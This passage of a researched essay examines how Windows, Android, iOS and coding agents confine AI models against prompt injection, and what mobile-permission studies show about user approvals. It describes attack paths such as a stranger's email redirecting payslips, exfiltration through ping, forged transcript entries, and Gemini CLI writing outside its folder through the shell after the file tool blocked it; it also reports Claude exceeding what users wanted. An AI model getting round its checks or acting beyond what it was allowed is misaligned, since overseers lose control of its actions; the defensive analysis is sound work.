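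Programs often keep passwords and access keys in settings that other programs under the same account can read. When the researchers asked for such a secret, Codex CLI printed it in all five runs and Claude Code in four of five. Gemini CLI masked it every time, but that protection depended on the model's behavior, because nothing in the program's code required masking.

In the other test, somebody else changed a file while the agent was working on it. Most of the agents' tools would overwrite the change with an older version, but the change survived in all 99 valid runs because the model either reread the file before writing or only added to the end. A careful model may be enough protection against this kind of accident, but relying on one is less reassuring when an attacker can supply text that makes it less careful.

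A check outside the model can fail too if it covers only one way of doing something. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but in all five runs the model wrote the file there through the shell, which runs typed commands. In four of those runs, it had tried the file tool first and been blocked. This is a good argument for putting safeguards in the operating system rather than just anywhere outside the model. The file tool and the shell both have to go through the kernel, so a rule there can cover both. Codex CLI already relies on a kernel-enforced sandbox in its default mode.

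The kernel could also keep a better record than the agents do. All three agents save a transcript of their work, and when the researchers added a forged entry in the right format, all three loaded it when they resumed, as if the user had written it. After a theft of payslips, a log the assistant can't edit would help establish what happened, though it wouldn't prevent the theft.

Li and colleagues stress that even inside a sandbox around the whole agent, the user's words and a stranger's reach the same model and can lead to actions with the same authority. If the sandbox lets the assistant send email, it will also let out an email that the stranger's words prompted. Phones start from a better position than programmers' computers, because an assistant installed as an ordinary app already runs in a sandbox. An assistant built into the phone is harder to confine, since the company that sets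 its limits also wants it to do more than rival assistants.

### An assistant has no fixed job

Least privilege suits ordinary apps partly because each does a limited set of things. The developer can choose permissions to match, and an outsider can inspect the code to see whether the app needs those permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an assistant, by contrast, has no fixed function from which anyone could work out what access it needs, and that no developer can write a policy for a task the user hasn't thought of yet. The only statement of purpose is the user's request, and the user may know nothing about security.

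In one example, a user asks an assistant to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, saying that the job is done. The right policy would let the assistant open that issue and write in the comment box, and block access to everything else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change. The system could clear the assistant's memory and work out a new policy from the new request alone, but it would lose useful context. If it keeps the context, text that an attacker put on the page may influence the new policy.

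The operating system also needs to receive actions in a form that a rule can describe. An assistant that works through a browser produces clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicking at a certain point on the screen makes little sense. A research system called ceLLMate instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites, because posting a comment sends the same kind of message however the assistant clicked. Assistants that operate Android apps through their ordinary screens would create the same difficulty. Rules are much easier to apply when an assistant calls a named function such as "send email".

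Christodorescu and colleagues discuss several ways to supply the missing policy. One is a formal language for rules about which tools an assistant may use and under what conditions. Progent, one such system, cut the success rate of attacks from 41.2% to 2.2% in one set of tests. Somebody still has to write the rules, which an administrator can do in a company, but most phone owners don't have an administrator.

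A model could write the rules by predicting what access a request will need. This seems to put the unreliable component back in charge, and Christodorescu and colleagues warn that if a check is right 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%. Writing the rules before the assistant opens the mailbox reduces this risk, because the model has then read only the user's words and the stranger has had no chance to influence it. The model may still misunderstand the user, but an attacker would not have caused the mistake.

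A system called CaMeL works similarly. It turns the request into a short program before reading any untrusted data, and then prevents that data from changing the program's steps. This makes the assistant less flexible, because it can't easily change its plan when it finds something useful. A fixed plan also doesn't fully protect the payslips. If the plan is to look up the accountant's address in the mailbox and send the files there, the stranger can't add a step but can still supply the address.

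Information-flow control is meant to address this problem by labeling each piece of data with its source and keeping the label attached wherever the data goes. A rule could then accept an address from the user's contacts but require confirmation for one from a stranger's email. But once several pieces of data have passed through a model, nobody can tell which of them shaped the output. To be safe, the system has to give the output all of their labels. Before long everything has every label, and the rules can no longer separate trusted data from untrusted data.

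The system could also ask the user. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest a policy assistant that would fill gaps in a request, perhaps by asking which accountant the user means, and decide when to show a permission screen. Its value would depend on how people respond to such prompts, which researchers have long studied on phones.

Even a well-enforced rule fails if its author overlooks something. Claude Code used to ask for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran "ping", which checks whether another computer responds, without asking. A hidden instruction in a code file could make Claude Code read secret keys and send them out in the address it pinged. Christodorescu and colleagues expect that defending against prompt injection will require least privilege together with other defences.

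### When the harm is in the conversation

A companion chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts needs only internet access and the ability to display text, and it has permission for both. Even a perfect check of its permissions would therefore approve everything it did. Li and Zhao accept this limitation. They regard refusal training and filters as the right tools for harmful text, but leave open exactly how to distinguish content from action.

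An operating system can tell which app is open, when and for how long, and it may have a record that the phone belongs to a child. It can pass an age signal to the app, or let a parent block the app or limit its hours. These measures work on every chatbot, whichever model it uses, but they apply to the whole app, so a time limit cuts off helpful conversations as well as harmful ones. A teenager in distress at two in the morning may not be better off when the screen locks.

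To do more, the operating system would have to read the conversation. It could run a classifier on the text and offer a crisis line when the text suggests the user is at risk. The advantage is that this would cover apps whose makers had built no such protection. But the system would be making the same kind of probabilistic judgement that an app can make, usually with less of the conversation's history, and the phone would have to examine private messages.

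Some harms begin in conversation and end in an action. An assistant might persuade its user to send money to a fraudster, and the user might then approve the payment personally. No program would have exceeded its permissions, because the user is entitled to make the transfer. But if the banking app offers payments to the system as a named function, the operating system could at least delay large payments to new recipients, regardless of who or what persuaded the user.

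## The case for dividing the work, and how Windows, Android and iOS divide it now

An operating system can delay a bank payment only if the bank's developers have told it which function sends money. This safeguard takes work from both, because the bank understands its payments and the system controls what an assistant may run. People who hold the third position think most safeguards are like this. They would break each one into tasks and give each task to the layer with the information and control to do it. Almost anyone would find this reasonable in principle, but it is harder to specify which layer does what. Cullen O'Keefe's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor leaned toward this position in 2024 but didn't say in general which protections belong where.

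### Dividing by step, by service and by stage

Winecoff and Cooper (2026) make one of the more careful attempts to divide the work, in their case the work of checking children's ages. Their paper for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, is titled *Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance* and splits an age check into three steps. The first is to assess the user's age, perhaps from an identity document, a picture of the user's face or a parent's word. The second is to communicate the result to the app, and the third is to act on it, for instance by changing the app's default settings. One company can do all three, or several can share them.

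Winecoff and Cooper would make app developers legally accountable for the outcome, because developers control the features that put children at risk. A phone or a store can only allow or block a whole app, while a family may want a teenager to keep private messages with relatives but lose other features. The operating system's only duty would be to supply an age signal in broad bands, such as 13 to 17, when an app that legally needs it requests it. Developers could use that signal or get the age from somewhere else. App stores would have no duty to signal ages.

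This proposal covers safer default settings for young people, and Winecoff and Cooper accept that other purposes may need different rules. They agree with Tews that app makers should be accountable, but they also see a use for the operating system, since a parent can enter a child's age once instead of giving it to every app. They object to proposed US state laws that put the same duties on the phone's manufacturer, the maker of its operating system and the app store. An app might then receive two different ages for the same child, and it would be unclear which company had to resolve the discrepancy.

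Developers would still depend on other companies, and Winecoff and Cooper compare them to a restaurant, which must serve safe food even though its ingredients come from farmers and distributors. The restaurant does this by choosing its suppliers, signing contracts with them and auditing them. An app maker that distrusts the phone's age signal can likewise buy an age check elsewhere. The comparison is weaker for an assistant's actions, because the maker of a mail app can't choose a different iOS for its iPhone customers or inspect the conversation in which Siri picked a recipient.

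The three steps fit the payslip errand quite well. The user is best placed to establish the accountant's real address. Only the software that runs the assistant can track where an address came from while the assistant works. The operating system or the mail app then has to hold the email if the address came from a stranger, and even a perfect rule for doing so is useless unless the address's origin has been passed on.

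Microsoft's shared-responsibility model for AI services divides the work into three layers and assigns it according to what a customer buys. The "AI platform" layer, meaning the AI model and the machines that run it rather than an operating system, must filter harmful instructions and answers. The application layer must inspect what the app adds to each prompt and what it exchanges with plug-ins and other data sources. The usage layer covers accounts, devices, monitoring and staff behaviour. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, so a firm that subscribes to a finished product such as Copilot takes on the least responsibility. A firm that builds its own model needs deep expertise in both security and data science.

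Microsoft wrote this for organisations, which have somebody to manage accounts and train staff. A household usually doesn't, so at home the tasks in the usage layer go undone unless the operating system does them by default. Microsoft also notes that a provider may offer a protection as a setting for the customer to configure. This gives customers control, but they may not know they're responsible for configuring it.

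McDermid, Jia and Habli, safety researchers at the University of York, divide the work by stage in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). They call work on a general model "upstream". The developer tests whether the model can do things such as help somebody make a bioweapon, then retrains it or adds filters. "Downstream" work begins when somebody puts the technology to a particular use. Engineers start with a hazard, such as a syringe pump that delivers the wrong dose, and trace the faults that could cause it. Safety rules at this stage depend on the setting, so laboratory tests of a humanoid robot could not establish them all. In a care home, the robot needs a limit on the force it uses around frail people, while in a factory it mainly needs a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

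McDermid and colleagues observe that downstream engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure per million hours, while jailbreak attempts on models often have success rates in the tens of percent. Whether such a rate is tolerable depends on the use: a model that attackers can fool one time in ten might be acceptable in an app that recommends films, but would be a poor choice for an assistant with access to a mailbox. McDermid and colleagues therefore want upstream testers to pass on how a model tends to fail, so that each product's maker can work out what harm those failures would do in that product. They concede that translating general failures into particular hazards still needs research.

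They also warn that safeguards can fail together. Suppose a model and a filter each miss 10% of hidden instructions. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of the attacks get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If the filter misses exactly the attacks that the model misses, 10% get through, as many as without the filter. Two models trained on the same data probably have similar weaknesses, and so may a model and a filter adapted from it. Asking the user to confirm isn't an entirely independent safeguard either, because a plausible story about an accountant's move could fool the user as well as the model. A fixed rule about new addresses makes mistakes for quite different reasons. So a good division of the work should mix different kinds of safeguard, not just add more layers.

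### Windows gives the assistant its own account

Microsoft tried out its controls for Windows with Copilot Actions, an experimental feature that lets Copilot click, type and work with files on a PC. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) set out the principles in October. The feature began to reach Windows Insiders, who test early versions of Windows, on 17 November (*Copilot on Windows*, 2025).

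The first control is a setting that is off by default. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that only an administrator can turn it on, and that this turns it on for every user of the PC. A parent who turns it on to try Copilot Actions therefore also turns it on for a child's account on the same PC.

Windows gives each assistant its own account. This lets Windows apply stricter rules to the assistant than to its user, and helps an investigator distinguish the assistant's actions from the user's. The assistant works in an "agent workspace", a separate session with its own desktop, where it has only a limited view of what the user is doing. The workspace uses less memory and processing power than a virtual machine, which simulates a whole second computer.

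In the first preview, turning on the setting gave assistants read and write access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. By December 2025, newer test versions asked the user first. For each assistant, the user could choose to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it. An assistant's account can also open any folder that all users of the PC can open, and by default it can run any app installed for all users.

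These safeguards are deterministic but coarse, because one choice covers all six folders. Many people would keep their payslips in Documents, and Downloads is full of files that other people wrote. A single "yes" therefore gives the assistant both private data and untrusted content, which are two of Willison's three conditions, and a mail app or browser can supply the third. Permanent access to six folders falls well short of Microsoft's principles, which call for privileges that are granular, specific and limited in time.

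Copilot Actions also shows its progress, lets the user take over, and "may request" approval for sensitive steps. Microsoft's stated goal is stricter, with users approving every request for their data and every action. A useful assistant probably couldn't meet that goal, because doing a task yourself would be faster than approving every click. But the looser wording lets Copilot's designers decide which steps are sensitive.

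Microsoft still labelled these features a preview in June 2026. In October it wrote that Copilot "will be able to" act on a user's PC with permission, so the version for ordinary users had apparently not been released yet.

Developers got a finished product sooner. Microsoft Execution Containers confine an assistant, or part of one, to a list of files and network addresses. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview in June, and Millward's *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026) reported that the containers became generally available in October. In Microsoft's example, a coding assistant asked to update a website needs to change the site's files and may need to read the server's settings, but it shouldn't change those settings. If it decides that changing them is the quickest way to finish, the container is designed to block the change.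 Microsoft says that "An agent cannot be its own security authority," so the assistant can't edit the list.

The app's developer or a company's IT administrator writes the list, and Windows enforces it even if it was written carelessly. Developers also choose whether the container holds the whole assistant or only the code the assistant generates. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, uses it for generated code. Anything outside the container is a possible way around it, much as the shell was for Gemini CLI. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* tells developers that human confirmation "can remain" part of the workflow for sensitive actions, which leaves that choice to them as well.

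Companies will eventually manage containers centrally through Intune, Microsoft's service for controlling work devices. This feature was still in preview in November 2026, according to *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, a blogger's guide to the company's announcements (Burgerhout, 2026). Intune would also flag any PC with an unapproved assistant, and another Microsoft service would then block that PC from company data. In June, Microsoft was also planning a stronger container that relies on the processor to separate virtual machines. The company cited research on language models' growing ability to escape sandboxes.

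Windows also has a probabilistic safeguard. Microsoft's antivirus program, Defender, checks for prompt injection as well as ordinary malware, and both home users and companies get this protection.

### Android checks the caller, then relies on the user

On Android, an assistant can use an app in two ways, each with different safeguards. With AppFunctions, the app's developer decides which functions to offer, and Google decides which assistants may hold the permission to call them. The permission check is deterministic, but it verifies only which assistant is calling. A cautious developer can reduce the remaining danger by offering fewer functions. For example, a mail app might offer a function that saves a draft but none that sends it, leaving the user to press "send" in the app.

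Screen automation gives the developer no such choice, because the assistant operates the app's ordinary buttons. McCullough's account of the early preview describes two protections, both of which depend on the user. Gemini alerts the user before a sensitive step such as a purchase, and a live view shows what Gemini is doing and lets the user take over at any point.

The live view works only while somebody is watching, and people hand over a grocery order largely to avoid watching it, so the alert is more important. Google designed Gemini to give the alert, but the trigger could be a fixed rule that recognises a payment screen or the model's judgement that a step is sensitive. If the model decides, the alert is not guaranteed, and a hidden instruction that misleads Gemini about the task might also mislead it about whether to ask. Purchases are easy to recognise, but whether sending an email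 is sensitive depends on what is attached and who receives it.

### iOS sets a minimum for some actions

App Intents is Apple's counterpart to AppFunctions. A developer can build an action using one of Apple's schemas, which are standard descriptions of common actions such as deleting photos. Adopting a schema makes the action available to the Siri model and automatically attaches Apple's data on how risky the action is. According to Apple's developer talk, riskier actions include those that delete things, send data out or change shared content.

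iOS combines this risk data with the current state of the system to decide whether an action needs the user's confirmation. If the user declines, the action never runs. Apple illustrates why the current state matters with a brewing timer in an imaginary app for tea lovers. Even setting a timer can be risky, because the model also writes the timer's label, and an attacker's hidden text could make it write further instructions there. When the user later asks for a list of timers, the label enters the model's input and the attack begins again. Apple therefore doesn't exempt timers from confirmation, and whether iOS asks for it depends on the circumstances.

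The block after a refusal is deterministic. Apple doesn't explain how iOS weighs the two kinds of information, so it's unclear whether the decision to ask is deterministic too. Sending payslips would presumably count as risky, since it sends data out.

A second control protects stolen phones. Siri works on a locked phone, so a thief could try to delete photos or extract data by talking to it. Each schema has a default rule on whether the phone must be unlocked first. Developers can make the rule stricter but not weaker. An app with a weaker rule won't build, and the error message gives the minimum. This split is sensible because Apple knows roughly how sensitive photos are in general, while the developer knows whether the photos in a particular app are medical scans. For custom actions that follow no schema, the developer sets the rule.

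Apple sets no comparable minimum in the part of the talk about the Foundation Models framework, which developers use to build assistants into their own apps. It supplies checkpoints where developers can put rules. One runs before every tool call, and the tool doesn't run if the developer's code raises an error. In Apple's example, the tea app uses this checkpoint to ask for confirmation before it orders tea. A single piece of code covers every tool call, but the developer has to add it, decide which tools need confirmation and write the confirmation. If the developer skips this step, the app could spend the user's money without asking.

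Another checkpoint runs before the model reads its input. The developer can use it to remove personal details so that the model can't leak them, or to add the spotlighting tags that mark a stranger's text as untrusted. The change lasts for only one pass through the model, so the code has to repeat it each time unless the developer takes steps to keep it. Removing a known field, such as a phone number, can be deterministic, while the protection from the tags is probabilistic.

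The framework also includes Apple's filters for harmful content in prompts and answers. In iOS 26, the previous version, developers could already choose a more permissive setting for jobs such as summarising an article. The filters are probabilistic and screen for content such as violence or self-harm, which a polite sentence about an accountant's new address does not contain.

The talk leaves app makers with a lot of work. It asks them to list every source of text that an outsider can write to, including the calendar, because anybody can send an invitation. It then asks them to work out what harm an attacker could do with each action and decide which actions need a confirmation or an unlocked phone. Apple presents these steps only as a way to reduce the risk, because indirect prompt injection is still unsolved. Apple says it used some of the same techniques in designing Siri AI, but it has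 a large security staff to apply them and a two-person team doesn't.

| Control | Who sets it | Who or what can weaken it | Deterministic or probabilistic | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Windows:** setting for agentic features, off by default | Microsoft | An administrator, for every user of the PC | Deterministic | Preview in June 2026 |
| **Windows:** separate account and workspace | Microsoft | The user, by sharing more files with the account | Deterministic | Preview in June 2026 |
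| **Windows:** access to six folders | The user, for each assistant | The user, by choosing to allow it always | Deterministic | Preview in June 2026 |
| **Windows:** Execution Containers | The app's developer or an IT administrator | The same people, by writing a loose list | Deterministic | Released October 2026; Intune controls in preview |
| **Android:** permission to call AppFunctions | Google | Google, by granting it more widely | Deterministic | Limited access in May 2026 |
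| **Android:** live view of screen automation | Google | A user who isn't watching | Neither; it relies on human attention | Early preview in 2026 |
| **Android:** alert before a purchase | Google | A user who approves without reading, and perhaps an attacker who misleads Gemini | Unclear | Early preview in 2026 |
| **iOS:** confirmation of risky App Intents | Apple; developers can add more | A user who approves without reading | Blocking is deterministic; the risk assessment is unclear | iOS 27 |
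| **iOS:** unlocking the phone first | Apple sets the minimum for schemas | Nobody, below the minimum; the developer, for custom actions | Deterministic | iOS 27 |
| **iOS:** checkpoint before a tool runs | The app's developer | The developer, by leaving it out | Deterministic if the developer writes a fixed rule | iOS 27 |
| **iOS:** tags around untrusted text | The app's developer | An attacker who words the text to cancel them | Probabilistic | iOS 27 |
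| **iOS:** content filters in Foundation Models | Apple | The developer, for some tasks | Probabilistic | Available since iOS 26 |

### When each party expects another to act

Critics of divided duties worry that each party will leave the hard part to somebody else. In the payslip case, the mail app's developer could reasonably assume that iOS will ask the user before anything leaves the phone. Apple could assume that the user will read the address. The user may think that an assistant from Apple would have checked it, and the model's provider may expect the app to have marked the newsletter as untrusted. Everyone has done something defensible, but the payslips still reach the stranger because nobody had the job of comparing the new address with the forty earlier emails to the accountant.

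Regulators can also miss risks that cross the boundaries between their fields. McDermid and colleagues point out that a maritime authority can examine an AI system that plans ships' voyages but has neither the legal power nor the staff to look beyond shipping. If a common flaw made the booking systems for trains, ships and planes all fail at once, no transport regulator would have been looking for it. They suggest that national AI regulators should watch for such shared risks and advise specialist regulators, which should report problems that go beyond their own field.

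Giving everyone the same duty doesn't solve this. Winecoff and Cooper found that overlapping duties also make it unclear who is responsible, and every extra company that handles a child's age could leak or misuse it. But safety engineers duplicate protections on purpose. The two views are compatible if duplication does more harm in some cases than in others. Having both iOS and the mail app check a recipient does little harm, provided they don't both interrupt the user. When two companies each collect birth dates, though, a thief could steal them from either one.

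Supporters of dividing the work reply that each duty should be named and given a minimum standard. In the payslip example, the assistant's maker might be required to report where it found an address, the mail app to tell the operating system when an address is new, and the operating system to show both facts in the confirmation. An outsider could test each duty separately, and after a theft could fairly easily find out which company had failed. The minimum matters because it protects even the app of a small developer who has never heard of prompt injection. Apple's rule about unlocking the phone already works this way, and its risk data for schemas comes close.

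This reply is convincing for actions that somebody has listed in advance. Apple's minimum unlocking rules come from its schemas, so they don't cover custom actions or tools that a developer invents for an assistant inside an app. Microsoft's containers have a similar weakness, because Windows guarantees to enforce the list but the developer decides what is on it. A platform could require confirmation for any tool that spends money or deletes data, but it would have to rely on developers to say which tools do that, or inspect the tools itself.

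A law could make Apple, Google or the app's maker responsible for detecting every hidden instruction. That would make it clear who had to pay when one got through, but some still would, because nobody yet knows how to detect them all. The duties that can be enforced now are more modest, such as showing the full address, keeping a log, and asking the user before money or private files leave the device.

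## Can people and systems say in advance what an assistant may do? Evidence from mobile permissions

Asking the user before money or private files leave a device helps only if the user reads and understands the question. Phone users have been answering such questions for more than fifteen years. Apple and Google have redesigned the prompts several times, mostly because people approved without reading or because one "yes" allowed far more than the user intended.

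### From a list at installation to a grant that expires

Android originally showed users a list of the permissions an app requested when they installed it, and they could either accept them all or not install the app. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, and Google didn't review apps before they reached the store, so a lot depended on users reading the list.

Most people didn't read the list of permissions an app requested. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed 25 others, whom they watched install an app on their own phones. In each group, 17% looked at the permissions. Of the people they watched, 42% didn't know the list existed, and three others said they used to read it but had stopped.

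The survey also asked each person what three of the permissions allowed, and only 3% answered all three questions correctly. The marking was strict, since people had to tick every right option and no wrong ones, and over half the answers included something right. Some of the wording was also misleading. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and while 35% of people knew it let an app place calls, 32% thought it let an app charge their credit card. Even the researchers made a mistake when they wrote the question about the camera. They assumed the camera permission didn't cover the photo library, and later discovered that any app could view or edit the library without any permission.

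The iPhone instead prompted users for permission when an app first tried to use something sensitive, such as their location. Android switched to this approach with version 6.0 in 2015. A user who has just tapped "find shops near me" can see why the app needs their location, and can refuse that one permission and keep the app.

For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people phones with a modified version of Android to use as their own for a week. The phones recorded 27 million requests for protected resources, more than 100,000 per person per day. In 75% of cases the user had no sign that the app was running, and in 60% the screen was off. A person who answers a prompt by letting a map app see their location while they look for a street therefore also allows thousands of later requests that they will never notice.

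Asking users every time would be unworkable. Apps obtained a participant's location, text messages or browsing history about 5,100 times a day, or roughly once every 17 seconds. But participants did want to block many requests. At the end of the week, they looked at screenshots of what they had been doing when an app used one of twelve sensitive permissions, and said they would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests they saw. For about half of these, they objected that the app didn't need the data for what it was doing. For another third, they objected that the data was private, whether or not the app needed it.

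Later changes mostly made a "yes" cover less.

| Change | Where and when | Failure it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Request at first use | Early iPhones; Android 6.0 (2015) | People ignored a long list, and could only take all of it or nothing |
| Location only while the app is in use | iOS 8 (2014); Android 10 (2019) | Apps collected data when nobody was using them |
| One-time grant | iOS 13 (2019); Android 11 (2020) | A single "yes" lasted until the user went looking for the setting |
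| Automatic expiry for apps that the user has stopped opening | Android 11 (2020) | Forgotten apps kept their access |
| Approximate location | iOS 14 (2020); Android 12 (2021) | A weather app learned the user's street when it needed only the town |
| Apple's tracking prompt | iOS 14.5 (2021) | Advertisers could follow people between apps unless they found a setting to stop it |

People wanted at least some of these narrower grants. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,719 people in ten countries for 30 days on their own phones and recorded about 36,000 permission decisions. Users would have preferred a temporary grant in 24% of the cases they were asked about. Among people with Android 10, two-thirds of those who gave an app access to their location allowed it only while they were using the app.

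### What phones enforced and what they left to people

Phones have been good at withholding a particular resource from a particular app, but some apps have found ways around this protection. Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019), in *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, found that apps could obtain protected data without the required permission. Some used side channels, getting the same information from a place the system had failed to guard. Others used covert channels, in which an app with the permission passes the data to one without it. Google can close a side channel once somebody reports it, and the fix protects even people who never read a permission prompt.

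The judgement left to the user was much less reliable, although people weren't answering at random. Participants in Cao's study refused 16.7% of requests overall, 12.2% of those they had expected and 26.9% of those they hadn't. They were more likely to refuse unexpected requests, but still granted almost three-quarters of them. The overall refusal rate is less than half of the 35% of requests that Wijesekera's participants said they would have blocked. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Wijesekera's participants were asked about past requests, many of them made in the background, and refusing had no consequences for them. A person who refuses a real prompt may lose the feature they were trying to use.

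It's unclear whether an app's explanation makes people more willing to grant a permission or just moves their refusals to another screen. Cao and colleagues report that people refused 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those that didn't. But many apps explain themselves in a dialog of their own, and if the user taps "Not now" there, the app never makes the official request and the refusal isn't counted. The researchers found 540 such refusals. Adding them to the roughly 1,800 explained requests would raise the refusal rate to about 28%. That figure is rough, since one person may have refused the same app repeatedly and some of the messages may have come from web pages.

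People were also poor at predicting which permissions an app would request. Cao and colleagues asked some users, as they installed an app, which permissions it would need. For each of six common permissions, users expected a request that never came in 68% to 83% of cases and predicted correctly in only 7% to 20%. Some of the missing requests may belong to features that the user never opened. But if people can't predict what an ordinary app will ask for, they are unlikely to do better with an assistant, which has no fixed job.

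Once an app has the data, the phone has little control over what happens next. A photo-sharing app with access to the user's photos can copy them to its company's servers, and changing the phone's settings later won't bring them back. With its tracking prompt, Apple also tries to control how data is used. The prompt asks whether the app may track the user across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, iOS always withholds the advertising identifier, a number that lets different companies recognise the same phone. But two companies can still match an email address that the user typed into both their apps, or recognise the phone by a combination of ordinary details such as its model, language and time zone. Apple's rules forbid this after a refusal, but iOS can't monitor what happens on a company's servers, so Apple has to rely on inspecting apps and punishing developers.

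An assistant with access to the mailbox raises the same problems. By granting that access, the user approved in advance a long series of actions they couldn't foresee, and once the assistant has sent the payslips to the stranger, revoking its access doesn't get them back.

### What kinds of permission assistants offer

Michael and Roesner (2026) explain in *How Agents Ask for Permission* why a single set of limits for everybody isn't enough, even though it would spare users from having to decide. Suppose an assistant's maker blocks it from sending passport details to any website except a recognised airline's. That rule would be too strict for a customer who books through a small specialist travel agency, and too loose for one who never wants an assistant to send their passport details anywhere.

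Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems, mostly from research papers, that can set different limits for different users. One system appears twice in the table because it offers two methods.

| How the user sets the limits | Systems | A likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary language | 6 | Software has to turn a loose sentence into an exact rule |
| The user sets nothing, and a model predicts the limits from the request or the situation | 5 | The user may never see what the model decided |
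| By choosing from fixed options, such as "always", "once" or "never" | 5 | The options may be too broad for the task |
| By labelling information, for instance as public or private | 3 | Users can often label only their own request, and not a stranger's email |
| By filling in structured rules | 2 | Somebody has to learn the format |
| By writing program code | 1 | Most people can't |

These systems are meant to save users effort, state the rules with mathematical precision, and enforce them deterministically. Twelve of them enforce rules deterministically, but none fully achieves all three aims. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which phones have allowed for years.

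In May and June 2026 Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial products: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, and two assistants that work on the user's computer, Claude Cowork and Codex. Four used fixed options much like a phone's, and often stopped to ask for permission. ChatGPT's agent mode, the exception, controls a browser on a remote computer. It had no permission settings for that browser, and it used Gmail there without the approval that ChatGPT needed in an ordinary chat.

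The settings didn't always do what their names suggested. When Claude's permission to create email drafts was set to "Needs approval", Claude created a draft without asking, and the record of the request showed that no approval was required. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A draft does little harm, since the user still has to send it, but somebody who picks "Needs approval" will assume they'll see each request. The only stricter setting blocked the tool.

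In Claude Cowork, a new session started without the old permissions, but an old session kept its access to a folder, and the researchers found no way to withdraw that access within the app. These products change quickly, so any of this may already be out of date. The findings suggest that assistant makers have copied the phone's permission prompt but not yet its settings page, where users can see old decisions and undo them.

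### How often people say yes

The best recent figures on how often users approve requests come from Anthropic and cover Claude Code, its assistant for programmers, which by default used to ask before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%.

If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfectly attentive programmer would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people notice the dangerous commands, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers who believed they were in a coding study. In each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and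 about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more prompts.

Anthropic was testing a replacement for these prompts, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so some may have approved commands they would refuse at work. That could explain much of the low overall rate, but it doesn't so easily explain why the rate fell as sessions went on. The fall looks like the habit described by Felt's three participants, who said they had stopped reading Android's list.

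According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point either turned the checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Security prompts that appear too often may therefore protect people less than rarer ones, because people look for a way to turn them off.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. They probably rejected most of these because the plan was poor, not because it was dangerous, but they were evidently reading the plans. A plan describes the whole task in terms the user cares about, while a prompt shows a single technical step out of context. For the payslips, the assistant would ask one question that shows the full address and where it came from, instead of sending separate prompts to search the mailbox, open a message and attach a file.

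Anthropic responded by letting software make most of the approval decisions. In auto mode, harmless actions such as reading a file go ahead at once, and a classifier judges the riskier ones. At its launch in March 2026, auto mode was available only on Team plans and needed an administrator's approval, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. By August it was the default on most plans for individuals and small teams, and in October Anthropic announced it as the default for most of its Claude apps.

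The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. In an earlier, harder test, Anthropic used 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a programmer who asks Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Phone users face the same difficulty when they say "yes" to one thing in a permission prompt and it turns out to cover another.

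The classifier receives the user's messages and the action that Claude proposes, but none of the emails, files or web pages that Claude has read. Anthropic withholds these so that a stranger's hidden text can't influence the classifier, and withholds Claude's own explanations so that Claude can't use them to get a bad action approved. This is sensible, but it means that the classifier has no record of where an address came from. If the user says "Send the payslips to my accountant" and Claude proposes emailing them to an address the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the address is the accountant's or the thief's. Anthropic uses a separate filter to look for hidden instructions in incoming text, and that filter would have to detect the stranger's instruction.

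Anthropic also commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to test models against hidden instructions, with 720 attempts on each. None succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without auto mode, so the models' own training was already stopping nearly all of them. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of attempts succeeded when the model ran without checks and 5.8% when OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode reviewed its actions. The outside check prevented far more attacks on this weaker model, but more still succeeded than against Claude with no check. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

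### Rules that software writes

A classifier judges each action as it arises, and nobody can read its judgements beforehand. Several research groups have tried to produce written rules without making the user write them. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CSAgent, a system that works in two stages.

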